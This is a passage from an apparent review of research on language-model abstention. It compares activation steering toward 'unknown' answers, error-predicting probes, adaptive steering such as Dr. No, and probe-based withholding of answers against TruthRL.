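Steering can make a model abstain more, but often on the wrong questions. When Itai and colleagues added any of their three directions, the model declined more of the questions it should have answered. In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), steering towards the answer "unknown" switched the model to that answer on 23.1% of ambiguous questions, where it was correct, and on 20.8% of questions whose context gave the answer, where it was wrong. These rates are nearly equal (d′ of about 0.08). On questions about religion, steering affected a slightly larger share of the answerable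 questions than of the ambiguous ones, and accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 48% to 8%.

Kazei found that steering a model's activations towards abstention mainly affected the opening words of its replies. Qwen3-1.7B's abstentions usually began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Under strong steering, all of its replies to 30 questions it had previously got wrong began with refusal wording, but only 30% ended as abstentions, while the rest went on to give an answer. Making the model start with the same words, without steering, produced about the same share of abstentions. Strong steering on 30 questions it had answered correctly also turned about ten of the answers into wrong ones, so steering created roughly as many errors as it removed.

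The abstentions also withheld little knowledge. When Kazei steered the model away from abstaining on questions it had declined about recent events, 77% of its replies were wrong.

*Dr. No* had more success by adjusting the steering to each question. It strengthens features linked to abstention and weakens those linked to answering, but mainly when the abstention features are already active. On one set of questions about images, this balanced answering and abstaining better than several methods that withhold low-confidence answers. Caution alone probably doesn't explain the advantage, because the researchers also tuned the other methods' confidence cutoffs. Among questions with no answer, steering worked best when the question did not fit the image, and less well when the correct answer was missing from the options or the model had to combine several facts.

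### Why a good probe does not imply a good prompt

A probe that predicts a model's errors shows that the activations contain information about those errors, but not that the model uses this information or that any prompt could make it do so. Researchers train the probe on questions with known answers and can apply it to whichever layer works best, while a prompt only changes the text the model processes. For the information to appear in the reply, the model's later computations must turn it into an answer or an expression of doubt, and the model may never have been trained to do that. A probe can also detect something other than correctness, as when Tran's frozen probe followed whichever answer the model had settled on.

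*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used 4,000 questions about obscure subjects to test the gap between reading activations and changing them. In LLaMA and Gemma, a probe was better than the entropy of the first word at identifying recoverable errors, which are wrong answers to questions that the model could answer correctly in another attempt. In Qwen, the probe did better only when the test included abstentions. Steering corrected 11% of these errors in LLaMA, 3% in Qwen and 3% in Gemma, while steering in a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9% respectively. There were only 33 to 71 such errors per model, so the differences are unreliable, but there is no sign that steering retrieved the missing facts. The researchers think it changed the model's choice in a few cases where the possible answers were already nearly tied.

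Experiments in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) support that explanation. A direction designed to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong. Using it to make a model more "confident" could therefore strengthen an error.

Training can also widen the gap between what a probe can detect in a model's activations and what the model expresses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained three open models only to answer more accurately. This often made the models' own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A new probe fitted to the trained model's activations largely kept that ability, so the activations still contained much of the information.

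Zhang and colleagues used the probe to withhold doubtful answers, so the model did not have to express doubt itself. They compared this system with TruthRL, which trains a model to answer and to abstain in the same process. When both systems answered the same share of questions, the one with the probe had an average error rate 1.5 points lower and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

They also examined why models trained to abstain do well. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. When the researchers instead withheld the original model's answers if repeated attempts disagreed in meaning, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

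A developer who can read a model's activations may therefore do better by using a probe to choose which answers to show than by searching for a prompt that makes the model flag its errors. The developer has to train the probe on questions with known answers and retrain it whenever the model changes.
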